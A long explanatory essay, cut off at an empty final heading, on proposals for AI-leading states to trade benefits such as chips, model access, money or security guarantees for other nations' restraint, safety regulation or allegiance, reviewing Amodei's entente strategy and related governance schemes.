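# Conditional offers of AI benefits from a leading coalition to other nations

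## The proposal to trade AI benefits for restraint or support

A conditional offer of AI benefits is a promise by the states that lead in artificial intelligence to share its benefits with states that do something in return. The benefits might be medicines, faster economic growth or access to the AI systems themselves. Depending on the proposal, a receiving state might have to stay out of the race to build the most capable AI, adopt common safety rules, or support the leading states politically. The best-known version is the "entente strategy", which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US AI company Anthropic, proposed in October 2024 and restated in June 2026. The US government has since tried related offers, including Pax Silica, a US-led grouping of states along the AI supply chain.

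All such schemes involve three roles. The leader is the state or coalition that has the most capable AI and makes the offer. A recipient is any state that receives the offer, even if it could build such AI itself. A rival is a state that can compete with the leader for the most capable AI, today mainly China.

### Why so few states hold frontier AI

"Frontier" AI means the most capable current models. Building them requires compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres used to train models and run them for users. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on AI competition between the United States and China, most past gains in capability came from using more compute. Talent, data and better algorithms also matter, but a company short of chips can do little with them.

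According to *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel dominate the chip supply chain outside China. Other states cannot easily buy their way in. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, modelled data centre finances and found that computing equipment, which costs about the same everywhere, accounts for the large majority of the capital cost. Cheap land and labour therefore help little, and a subsidy has to be very large to make a difference. The same study concludes that no democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, which is one practical argument for a coalition.

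Export controls, which restrict what companies may sell abroad, are the leader's main way of keeping the supply chain to itself. Three successive US administrations have used these laws to keep the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as the US chipmaker Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

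In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead in models at "at least several months", much less than the gap in chips might suggest. It attributes this to the excellent staff at Chinese labs and to leaks in the export controls. Smugglers bring chips into China, and Chinese firms rent restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, which is legal because the law covers chip sales but not remote use. Some labs also distil American models, using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers on which they train their own models. Anthropic concludes that Washington should close the leaks. A sceptic could instead conclude that a leader finds it hard to withhold this technology for long, and so cannot demand much in return for sharing it.

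Open-weight models make withholding even harder. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, anyone can download the model, run it and remove its safeguards. A leader that shares AI this way cannot withdraw it as punishment if a recipient later breaks the deal. A recipient that can download a good enough model from one of the leader's rivals also has less reason to make a deal. Zelikow and colleagues warned in late 2024 that the world's best open-weight model might already be Chinese.

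### Why a leader might want others to hold back

Some of the reasons concern power. Anthropic expects frontier AI to shape the military balance, speed up research on other weapons and technologies, and let an authoritarian government watch and repress its people with few human enforcers. It cites its own model, Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and chain them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have been the first able to use it against American infrastructure.

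Other reasons concern safety and would apply even if every competitor were friendly. When labs are closely matched, each feels pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers at the leading labs who doubt they can safely slow down on their own and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field.

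The two kinds of reason can support different policies. Someone who fears Chinese power wants China to stop and the United States to keep going, while someone who fears the race itself wants everyone to slow down, including the leader. Conditional offers usually come from the first camp. Anthropic argues that a comfortable lead serves both aims because it gives democracies time to set rules and gives Washington leverage in safety talks with Beijing. That may be right, but Anthropic is not neutral, since it sells the models in question and competes with the labs it wants to restrain.

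Countries without frontier AI also have a reason to want a bargain. The policy researcher Anton Leicht told the 80,000 Hours podcast that by default these countries will bear all the risks of AI as it spreads through their societies and get very little of the benefit. A good offer from the leading coalition would change that.

### The entente strategy of 2024

Amodei set out the strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay mostly about what AI could do for health, prosperity and work if things go well. The passage on the entente takes up barely two paragraphs. Amodei expects AI to improve health almost by its nature, but sees no strong reason to think it will favour democracy or peace, since it is just as useful for propaganda and surveillance. He therefore argues that democracies must have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, and offers the strategy as his "current guess" at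 the best way to achieve this.

The coalition first builds a lead by securing the supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Amodei adds that even a temporary advantage would be enough. The coalition then uses AI to achieve robust military superiority, which is the "stick". As the "carrot", it offers to distribute the benefits of powerful AI to a wider and wider group of countries in exchange for their support for its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the 1953 American initiative that offered countries help with civilian nuclear technology if they would forgo military uses.

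As more of the world joins, the coalition isolates its worst adversaries, until they too are better off taking what Amodei calls "the same bargain as the rest of the world". They give up competing with the democracies, receive all the benefits, and avoid fighting a superior foe. If this works, it could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union fell and liberal democracy seemed to have won for good. Amodei says this would be difficult and would take close cooperation between companies and governments, as well as "extraordinarily wise decisions about the balance between carrot and stick".

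The offer to a rival differs from the offer to a small country, which gets benefits in return for political support. A rival would have to give up its place in the most important technology of the age, and part of what it gets in return is that the coalition does not use its military superiority against it. The rival also has reason to doubt that the deal would leave it in peace. The Chinese Communist Party would presumably read "eternal 1991" as a promise of its own end, and Amodei also hopes that democracies will supply information and AI services that autocracies cannot block, and that these will gradually tilt the world towards democracy.

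It is also unclear which benefits would be conditional. In the preceding section of his essay, Amodei writes that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for the rest. He hopes that perhaps half of AI's health benefits will reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI, and he describes 20% annual growth across the developing world as a dream scenario. He attaches no political condition to any of this. But if a malaria vaccine goes to every country out of moral duty, the coalition cannot also use it as a reward for loyalty. Amodei does not say which benefits he would make conditional, and anyone who designs a real offer will have to decide.

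Amodei says in footnote 26 that the name "entente" comes from the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American policy research institute, and that the paper "lays out roughly the strategy I describe". The word is French for an understanding, and English speakers know it best from the alignment of Britain, France and Russia before the First World War. The physicist Max Tegmark reports in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that some people privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". He objects that both sides would lose a race to build AI that nobody yet knows how to control.

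### The restatement of 2026

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, covers the first half of the strategy, the lead, by sketching two futures. In one, the US government closes the leaks in its export controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. The lead makes the United States and its allies more attractive partners, and having more partners strengthens the lead by giving them a larger market and more say over global rules. In the other, the US government does nothing, Chinese models stay a few months behind, and Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries because they are cheap and good enough. Both futures are illustrations rather than forecasts, and Anthropic assigns them no probabilities. The second is still useful to anyone planning an offer because it describes a world in which recipients have an alternative.

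Amodei repeated the offer a month later in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He seemed to put the stakes at least as high as before, writing that a nation three years behind in AI might be as outmatched by one at the frontier as medieval swordsmen would be by Marines from the Second World War. He wants a global coalition of democracies that draws others in by making membership steadily more attractive and staying outside steadily less so. He rejects treating AI as an export to "diffuse" around the world for commercial advantage.

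The 2026 version is much more specific about members' benefits and obligations. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their rules on the risks of AI in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. They would use AI to defend one another, protect one another from threats from AI, and cooperate on the economic shocks it brings. They would also use trade and regulatory policy to spread its benefits faster within the group. Each member would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home.

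Amodei insists that members would coordinate their policies without giving up sovereignty, and that each would keep "full authority over its own affairs". This is in slight tension with the conditions, some of which concern how a government treats its own citizens. One possible answer is that a state exercises its authority when it freely accepts terms, as it does when it signs any treaty. That answer is less convincing the worse the alternative is, and Amodei wants the disadvantages of staying outside to be "clear".

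The terms for difficult countries have also changed. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and later admit "less naturally aligned" countries that meet its standards. Under the 2024 terms, adversaries had to stop competing. Under the 2026 terms, any state can join, and ideally every state would, but it must first give up high-tech repression, and the coalition will "contain and outcompete" regimes that refuse. For a government that depends on surveillance to stay in power, the 2026 condition is arguably harder to accept.

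The restatement has only one sentence on developing countries, where the 2024 essay had a whole section. It says that coordinated approaches to deployment could help bring them the benefits of AI, and is followed by an example about harmonised approval of medicines. Only members get chips, the most valuable item on the members' list. Amodei does not explain how a poor country with no chip industry and little regulatory capacity would meet the standards, or whether it would get anything if it could not.

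### Two neighbouring proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar proposal before Amodei did. His 165-page essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, predicted a government-led American project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. *AGI as National Security*, a set of online notes on the essay, describes the two international arrangements he wanted to accompany the project. Close democratic allies would join a coalition modelled on the Quebec Agreement, the wartime pact under which the United States and Britain pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Other countries would come under a regime modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states forgo the weapon and keep access to civilian technology. Aschenbrenner therefore separates the partners who share the power from the states that receive benefits for forgoing it, whereas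 Amodei proposes a single coalition that keeps growing.

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's forecasts in May 2026 and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. US export controls had loosened, contrary to what Aschenbrenner expected.

The paper by Zelikow and colleagues, published by the Hoover Institution and the Carnegie Endowment in December 2024, is more cautious. It proposes circles of cooperation. A small core, built on the existing work between the American and British AI safety institutes, would study the most dangerous uses of AI and prepare defences. A larger circle would bring together the countries that supply compute under an updated Atoms for Peace, in which the leading AI producers share the benefits of safe AI and other member states accept safeguards and regulate AI at home. Export controls on key hardware,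 or limits on cloud computing, might enforce the deal. Members would not have to promote democracy, and a Chinese safety institute would be welcome in the wider group.

Zelikow and colleagues describe the swap but decline to endorse it, writing "We do not take a position", because governments have not yet worked out how they will relate to the companies that control the technology. This is a serious reason, since a government that promises other countries access to AI is promising something that private firms own. They also call it "premature and unwise" to rely on nuclear analogies that formalise a divide between haves and have-nots. Two of the paper's four authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jason Matheny, are among the people Amodei thanks for comments on the 2026 essay, so the two lines of thought have some connection.

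### What anyone designing or judging an offer must settle

None of the proposals specifies what a country would have to do in return for each benefit. The benefits could be as different as a vaccine, a subscription to a model and a shipment of chips. What the coalition asks for could vary just as much, from political support to adopting safety rules or staying out of the AI race.

A recipient may doubt that the leader will keep its promise. The recipient often has to act first, by forgoing its own programme or tying itself to the leader's supply chain, and the benefits come later, when the leader may have little need of its goodwill. The leader, in turn, worries that the recipient will stop cooperating once it has received benefits that cannot be taken back.

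Amodei's strategy combines benefits with pressure, and in both versions of the proposal the coalition acts to make refusing worse for other countries. Whether this makes the offer a coercive threat depends partly on what the leader would owe those countries if there were no deal.

Each country would decide whether to accept by comparing the offer with its alternatives, which would be different for a small democracy that already relies on American technology, a middle power with a chip industry, a poor country that can get Chinese models for free, and China itself.

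## Which benefits can be offered

Amodei's "carrot" could mean anything from vaccines to chips, so whoever designs the offer has to choose. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) provides a detailed inventory, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It sorts the options by stage of production into the resources that go into AI, access to the finished systems, and the money those systems earn.

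Dennis and colleagues also find three motives behind calls for sharing AI benefits. Some people want faster growth in poorer countries. Others want those countries to be able to build and regulate AI on their own terms, which they call technological self-determination. Leading states tend to want allies, markets and support for their preferred rules. A conditional offer comes from this last motive, but the recipient will probably judge it by the first two. These motives can conflict. For example, dependence on foreign AI is a drawback for a country that wants self-determination, but a leader that wants influence may welcome it.

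### Resources, access and money

Sharing resources means giving other countries compute, data, trained engineers or information about how to train models. This form of sharing best helps a recipient build its own AI, including models for languages and problems that foreign companies neglect. Dennis and colleagues consider compute especially attractive because a country can use it to train a new model, adapt an old one or run an application. A leader can ship chips or pay for cloud computing time, which it can later increase or cut.

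The main weakness of sharing resources is that each one depends on the others. Chips do little for a country without engineers, and engineers often leave. Reportedly, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022. About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access. Sharing resources also spreads the means to build dangerous systems and takes scarce chips from the leader's own labs.

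Countries with access to finished models don't have to pay to develop their own. People can use a model through an application, through an API (an interface that lets their own software send requests to a model on the developer's servers), or by downloading its weights. Governments can widen access with subsidies or export loans, and companies can charge less in poor countries. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least 20% of average income in low-income countries. Companies also have a reason to widen access, since they want more users. However, malicious users get access as well, and people without electricity, devices or training benefit little.

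Companies already sell their models in most countries without asking anything of the governments there. Dennis and colleagues note that benefit sharing may prove redundant if markets spread the benefits anyway. A donor would welcome that outcome, but a leading coalition can bargain only with what it can withhold. An offer of ordinary model access therefore gives a country little reason to accept conditions unless it includes a better price, a better model or more capacity than the country could already buy.

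Money is the most flexible benefit. A government can spend it on chips, AI subscriptions, or other needs such as roads. But money does not by itself give a country any say over AI, and it is hard to raise. Voters in rich countries have never been keen on large transfers abroad, and only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations' aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. Someone must also decide whether the money goes to governments, which may misuse it, or directly to citizens, which governments may resent.

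### Promises to share profits

The profits from AI, like the models, belong mostly to companies, so one option is for the companies to promise to share them. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies bind themselves in advance to donate part of any extreme profits. Its indicative threshold is an annual profit of 1% of gross world product, which today would be more than $1 trillion. A formula would set the amount owed according to the company's profits as a share of the world economy.

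The timing makes this attractive to companies, because a company that will probably never earn so much gives up little by signing and gains goodwill from employees, customers and governments. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the low expected cost also makes the promise lawful for American directors, who must act in the company's interest. The expected cost is low, however, because recipients will probably never be paid.

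The Windfall Clause also fits badly with a conditional offer. O'Keefe and colleagues want the body that distributes the money to be politically legitimate and secure from improper influence. A body that let the coalition steer money towards its supporters would presumably fail both tests. If the coalition did not steer the money, the clause might still do a lot of good, but no state would have a reason to change its policy to get a share.

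Another objection is that a windfall clause might make a company's managers race harder. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the clause in effect moves profits from outside investors to managers, who would go from having a few per cent of the profits to directing perhaps half. The original proposals, however, send the money to a trust that the developer does not control, which answers the objection if the trust really is independent.

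OpenAI's history suggests that such promises may not last when a company needs more investment. The company originally capped its investors' returns and assigned everything above the cap to a non-profit. Dennis and colleagues write that by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to abandon the cap to attract investors. They found no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to share profits above a threshold.

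Shares may be more reliable than pledges because courts and investors already know how to protect them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that foreign governments and citizens buy stakes in the leading AI companies. All shares could carry equal rights to profit but have 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, depending on their class. Anyone in the world might buy one-vote shares, but the offer of shares with more votes would be conditional, open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The plan favours countries that can afford shares, and the host government could still nationalise the company or tax away its profits. Bostrom therefore wants the host to rule out nationalisation and confiscatory taxes, though not ordinary ones. He also wants some of the data centres to be abroad, where other governments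 could seize them as a last resort.

### Security guarantees and decision rights

Dennis and colleagues mostly have development in mind. In *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024), Michel Justen asks what the US government could trade for other states' cooperation, and so arrives at a longer list. Besides money and access to AI, it includes national security benefits and "seats at the table".

The security benefits include protection in a war, help against terrorism, and technologies that favour defence, such as early warning systems or better protection against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. States build advanced AI partly because they fear what others will do with it, so a state that feels safe without its own programme has less reason to run one. There is demand for this kind of help. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported from the June 2026 G7 summit on a possible agreement to give members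 broader access to advanced models to strengthen their cyber defences. However, defensive technology can also create risks. Justen points out that better missile defence can upset nuclear deterrence, because a state with a good enough shield could strike first with little fear of retaliation.

A leader can also promise restraint. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) distinguishes two such promises. Under a sovereignty guarantee, the leader keeps its lead but promises not to use AI to threaten other states, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents. Under a balance-of-power guarantee, the leader agrees not to get too far ahead, for instance by capping the size of its models, sharing them, or giving others a veto.

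Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to vastly prefer the sovereignty guarantee because it lets them keep most of the gains from AI. States that are behind have good reason to want the other option. A treaty can ban the weapons that people foresee today, but by the time unforeseen ones appear, a state that is behind may be too weak to renegotiate. Compliance is also very hard to verify. Inspectors might eventually have to monitor a country's whole research system to check that nobody is developing a new way to defeat a nuclear deterrent.

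The coalition could offer other states a role in governing AI, ranging from nearly symbolic to very powerful. At the weak end, Justen suggests giving them regular updates on American AI development, or inviting them to add to the tests that new models must pass. At the strong end, they would help decide whether to build or deploy a system.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares ways to make such decisions in a joint project between the United States and its allies. The project could require all members to agree, give each member one vote, or base votes partly on contributions, as the International Monetary Fund does. Each method risks deadlock or the United States being outvoted. According to the paper, it is more likely that the United States would decide and consult its allies, who could leave if unhappy.

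Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a middle way for developing AGI, which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founding members. Deployment would therefore require the United States and at least five other founding members. This is a real constraint on the United States, although most of the world would have no part in these decisions. The note is work in progress, and its author expects many specifics to be wrong.

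### Benefit sharing and power sharing

Justen distinguishes benefit sharing, which gives another state something of value without significantly changing the balance of power between giver and receiver, from power sharing, which does change that balance. Providing a malaria vaccine or a restricted subscription to a model is benefit sharing, while providing the weights of a frontier model, offensive military technology or a veto over deployment is power sharing. Justen admits that the line is blurry. A very large payment that the leader cannot take back, for example, would also make the recipient more powerful.

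A state that gives up its own advanced AI programme will probably want power sharing. Suppose China stopped developing frontier AI in exchange for money and access to American models. The United States could later break the agreement and keep sole control of the technology, leaving China with little in return. If Chinese leaders foresaw this, they would refuse, and Justen suggests that they might even consider attacking American data centres to prevent it. More money would not fix the problem, because Chinese leaders would fear their position after the payments stopped.

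This argument seems right for a rival but much weaker for most other countries. A small state with no frontier programme gives up little independent power by promising not to start one. It may reasonably accept benefits alone if they are worth more than whatever else it has to give. A middle power that supplies essential chipmaking equipment is somewhere in between, because it has leverage it might lose.

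Power sharing can also defeat the leader's purpose. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and follower. The follower then has a better chance of winning, and may enter a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. This objection applies to weights and chips, but not so clearly to decision rights. A veto over the leader's deployments gives a rival more power without helping it build a better model. But the leader may then have to wait for its rival's permission to deploy a model.

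*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also describes proposals for what might be a physical veto, in which states hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them could halt development by withholding its key. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use such a veto often. They think it would be valuable in bargaining, since a state that can stop the leader can press it to slow down or share more.

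### The settings for model access

Access to a model can be a small benefit or a large transfer of power, depending on the details. Justen lists several settings that a leader can adjust separately, which are probably the most practical part of the scheme.

A leader can offer either a general model or a narrow one, built for a task such as diagnosing disease. Narrow models are easier to test and can be misused in fewer ways. But much of a general model's value comes from uses that nobody planned, which recipients of a narrow model would miss. Those unplanned uses also make general models hard to share safely. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international partnership to distribute advanced AI to underserved societies, and identifies the technology's dual use, civilian and military, as a main obstacle.

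The leader can also offer an older model. Justen suggests one to three generations behind the best, which protects the lead and gives the leader time to discover what the model can do. But if free Chinese models are only several months behind the American frontier, a recipient has little reason to sign an agreement to get a two-year-old model. An old model is worth having only if the leader has kept its recent ones private and moved far ahead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes such a case, in which an American system can do almost all remote work and China threatens war if development continues. The resulting agreement to slow down might give China the previous generation of models or a share of American growth.

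Filters make the model refuse certain requests or block dangerous answers before the user sees them. They reduce the risk that someone in the recipient country uses the model to design a weapon. They can also hinder legitimate work in biology and cybersecurity, where a government might most want help. A leader could relax the filters for a few vetted institutions, but it would have to trust them not to misuse the model.

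Monitoring can range from occasional audits to watching requests in real time. It helps the leader catch misuse and distillation by competitors, but it also means that a foreign company or government may see what the recipient's officials are asking. A ministry of defence would surely object to this, even if a ministry of agriculture might not, so close monitoring excludes some of the most valuable uses.

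The leader can make the model run slowly or limit how many copies run at once. These are among the few settings that reduce what a state can do with a model without making each answer worse. A slow model may be good enough for a doctor with a difficult case but nearly useless to a government that wants to process millions of tax returns. The limits also make it harder to use the model for a large hacking campaign or to speed up a rival AI programme.

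The most important setting for bargaining is whether the leader can withdraw access. The leader can cut off an API at any moment, but it loses that power, along with the filters and monitoring, once another nation has downloaded the weights. When Washington lifted its export controls on two Anthropic models at the end of June 2026, the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

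*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests one intermediate arrangement, which is to send weights securely to licensed companies or public agencies in each partner country, much as an enrichment plant sends uranium fuel to power stations. The licensees could adapt the model to local needs and sell access to it. Inspectors would have to make sure that the licensees did not copy the model or train it to do something dangerous.

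Aarne and Petrie describe a more ambitious version, in which the model would run on chips in the recipient's country, each with a tamper-resistant processor that enforces agreed rules. The recipient could use the model privately, and the leader could not take it back, but nobody could extract the weights or remove the safeguards. This would suit both sides, but it depends on hardware secure enough for hostile governments to trust, and breaking into a single device might be enough to steal the model. Aarne and Petrie expect existing commercial designs not to be secure enough.

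### Four packages compared

The ratings below are for a middle-income country with reliable electricity, some AI engineers and no frontier lab. A country without electricity would rate chips much lower, and China would care far more about the vote.

| Package | Usefulness to the recipient | Ease of withdrawal | Danger of misuse | Effect on the balance of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | High: pays for whatever the country needs most | Medium: the leader can stop future payments but not recover past ones | Low, though a government could spend it on weapons or chips | Small, unless the sums are very large and permanent |
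| Monitored access to a hosted model | Medium to high: ready to use at once, but worth less if free models are nearly as good | Very easy: the leader can cut access at any moment | Low to medium, depending on the filters | Small, and may favour the leader if the country comes to depend on it |
| Chips on the recipient's soil | High: the country can run, adapt or train models | Hard after delivery, but the leader can refuse to sell the next generation | High, unless inspections or secure hardware limit their use | Medium to large, depending on the number of chips |
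| A vote on deployment | Low for the economy, high for security | Hard if the country holds a physical key, easy if the vote exists only on paper | Low, though a state could use it to block good systems or extract favours | Large if binding, small if the leader only has to consult |

The benefit of having advanced chips fades unless a country can keep buying new ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which countries could buy large numbers of the most advanced chips only if they complied with international safeguards. A country that broke the rules would keep its chips but gradually fall behind, because chips become outdated within a few years or even months. Future chips might also require a regularly renewed electronic certificate and slow down or stop without one. Such chips would be almost as easy to withdraw as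 a subscription, so recipients would no doubt value them less.

The central difficulty in choosing a benefit is that a leader prefers to give what it can take back, while the recipient has reason to fear losing it. The power to withdraw a benefit lets the leader punish cheating and limit the damage if a government turns hostile. But the recipient knows that the leader could also withdraw it for an unrelated reason, such as a trade dispute or a change of president. Dennis and colleagues warn that a sudden withdrawal could leave a country more vulnerable than before, because it had planned around the benefit. For example, a hosted model that runs a country's hospitals is very useful, but the country's dependence on it also makes the threat of withdrawal very effective.

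Offering several benefits together can reduce the problem. Forethought proposes giving countries that stop training frontier models cheap but restricted API access, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that the project will not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and part of a 10% equity stake reserved for such countries. The leader could cut off API access within hours, but cancelling the shares would take longer and alarm other investors. Escrow and phased delivery can also help.

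A sensible rule is for the leader to offer benefits that are about as hard to reverse as the concessions it receives. A country that lends diplomatic support can stop whenever it likes, so it can reasonably accept a benefit that the leader can also stop, such as a subscription. But if a country closes its frontier labs and loses its best researchers, it cannot easily undo the decision, so it should want a benefit that the leader cannot easily take back.

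## What to ask for in return, and from whom

A leader needs to know which concession it wants before it can match a benefit to it. Strategists often conflate three concessions: promising not to build frontier AI (restraint), regulating AI for safety (safety rules), and siding with the coalition against a rival (allegiance). Amodei's two essays contain all three. But a government can accept one and refuse another. For example, China could regulate its labs strictly without siding with the United States, and Japan sides with the United States while regulating AI lightly.

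### Restraint, safety rules and allegiance

Most states would give up almost nothing by promising not to build frontier AI, because they could not build it anyway. The sacrifice would be real for China, for the United States if it makes the same promise, and for the few other countries that support ambitious developers of their own, such as France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. So the states that would give up least are the ones whose promise is worth least to the leader. Their promise is still worth something if it covers everything on their territory, since a country with no AI lab can host the data centre where a foreign lab trains its models.

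To recognise a breach, the parties have to define "frontier AI". The usual proxy is the number of computing operations used to train a model. A limit on operations is easy to write into an agreement, but algorithms improve, and developers then get a better model from the same amount of computing. If the limit covers only today's frontier, in a few years developers will be able to train equally capable models without reaching it. A government could also get close to the frontier without a huge training run, by training a strong open-weight model further or by distilling someone else's model. The parties would have to agree in advance whether that counts as a breach.

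Who benefits from restraint depends mostly on whether the leader also stops. If only the recipients stop, the leader keeps its lead, and others benefit only to the extent that having fewer developers reduces accidents and the pressure to rush. If the leader stops too, this benefits everyone who fears losing control of AI, but the leader gives up the most.

Adopting safety rules is hardest for countries with AI companies to regulate. A country with large developers would have to make them test their models and perhaps delay some releases. A country with no large developers needs only a law and a few officials, although even that is a burden for a small civil service. Statutes are public, so it is easy to see whether a country has adopted the rules. It is much harder to tell whether its regulator applies them, and governments can disagree in good faith about whether a particular test was strict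 enough.

Many states benefit from good safety rules, because an engineered disease or a runaway AI system would not stop at a border. Even rivals benefit, so safety rules are probably the condition that China would find easiest to accept. But they can also be self-serving, since a leader whose companies already meet an expensive standard has a commercial reason to make it compulsory for everyone.

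Allegiance is hardest on countries that do a lot of business with both sides. It is easier for close American allies, though Dutch and South Korean chip companies still lose Chinese sales when their governments follow American export controls. Some breaches are obvious, since a state cannot secretly join an international organisation, but others are a matter of opinion. It is unclear, for example, whether a ministry that downloads a free Chinese model has changed sides.

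Allegiance mainly serves the leader. A recipient that also fears the rival, as Japan does, shares the leader's interest, but Brazil may not see the rivalry as its concern. Allegiance by itself also doesn't make AI safer. Anthropic argues that a comfortable lead gives democracies time to set rules, but a rival that is losing suppliers and partners might also race harder.

These differences suggest asking different things of different states. A country with no frontier lab gives up little by agreeing to regulate the data centres on its soil and not to pass chips on. The leader mostly needs countries that make chipmaking equipment, such as the Netherlands and Japan, to coordinate their export controls with its own. Restraint in developing frontier AI justifies large benefits only if the state might otherwise build it, and a rival would probably insist that the restraint be mutual. Asking every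 state for everything means the leader has to offer more, and it gives each government more reasons to refuse.

### Offers that ask for safety rules

Cullen O'Keefe, who also led the work on the Windfall Clause, set out one such design in *Chips for Peace*, a July 2024 article in Lawfare. Coalition members would make three commitments. They would regulate frontier AI at home to reduce risks to public safety and global security. They would share the benefits of safe frontier AI widely, especially with states that would otherwise miss out. And they would stop non-members from undercutting the first two commitments, for instance through export controls on AI hardware and cloud computing.

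The commitments support one another. The controls are needed because a developer could otherwise escape the rules by moving to a country that had none, but they would look like a cartel of rich countries hoarding a valuable technology if the benefits weren't shared. The design also obliges the United States to regulate its own labs, as it asks other countries to do. It does require some allegiance, because members have to join in the export controls. However, those controls apply to any state that stays outside and undercuts the rules, and a rival could in principle escape them by regulating its own developers.

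Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes doing this by treaty, through a Secure Chips Agreement. An international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would harmonise and monitor national regulation of frontier AI. Such regulation might require risk assessments and official approval before a large training run, reports on how data centres are used, and checks before a model's release. States could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation.

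A state could therefore accept Belfield's agreement and still build frontier AI, as long as it regulated the work properly. This would change if the agreement were combined with the joint American and allied project that Belfield also discusses, and that project became the only place where frontier training could happen. The same control over chips would then keep states from building frontier AI on their own. Before signing, a government would want to know whether the agreement came with such an exclusive project.

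Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues proposed a scheme with a wider range of penalties in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An International AI Organization would certify states whose oversight of AI met an international standard, rather than certifying companies or individual models. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell uncertified states specialised chips. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring states to adopt both restrictions to be certified, so that each new member adds to the pressure on those still outside.

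Certifying states in this way has precedents. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and the United States restricts flights by airlines from countries that fall short of the organization's standards. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks are more cautious with those countries. In both cases the international body mainly assesses countries, and national governments or companies penalize those that fall short.

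The import ban gives the certification scheme a source of leverage that O'Keefe and Belfield mostly lack. Control over chips gives less leverage as other countries learn to make them, but access to American, European and Japanese customers would remain valuable to China even if it made all its own chips. But AI will soon play some part in making nearly everything. A ban on goods whose supply chains contain AI would then be close to a general trade embargo, which governments would hesitate to impose over a regulatory failing. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, which makes it easier for competing states to accept, though a government could avoid it by moving its most dangerous work into a military programme.

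### A moratorium that also binds the leader

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis ask for restraint from everyone. Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on developing it elsewhere. Companies could still build narrow systems for particular tasks. The consortium would be highly secure, put safety first, and distribute the benefits of its work equitably among the states that signed.

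MAGIC removes the most obvious complaint about a demand for restraint, that the leader asks others to stop while it carries on, because American companies would have to stop too. Members would also have less reason to fear falling behind one another, since the most capable systems would belong to all of them. In principle, this is a better deal for a rival than anything in the entente strategy.

But the United States would have to give up its lead, and its companies would lose their most valuable line of business. Nearly every state with a lot of compute would also need to join the moratorium, because one large country outside it could overtake the consortium or frighten members into leaving. And a single institution with the world's only advanced AI would be extremely powerful, so members would care a lot about who ran it. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments could be persuaded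 to adopt a moratorium and what laws would enforce it, so MAGIC is best read as describing what a fair demand for restraint might look like.

### The AI diffusion rule

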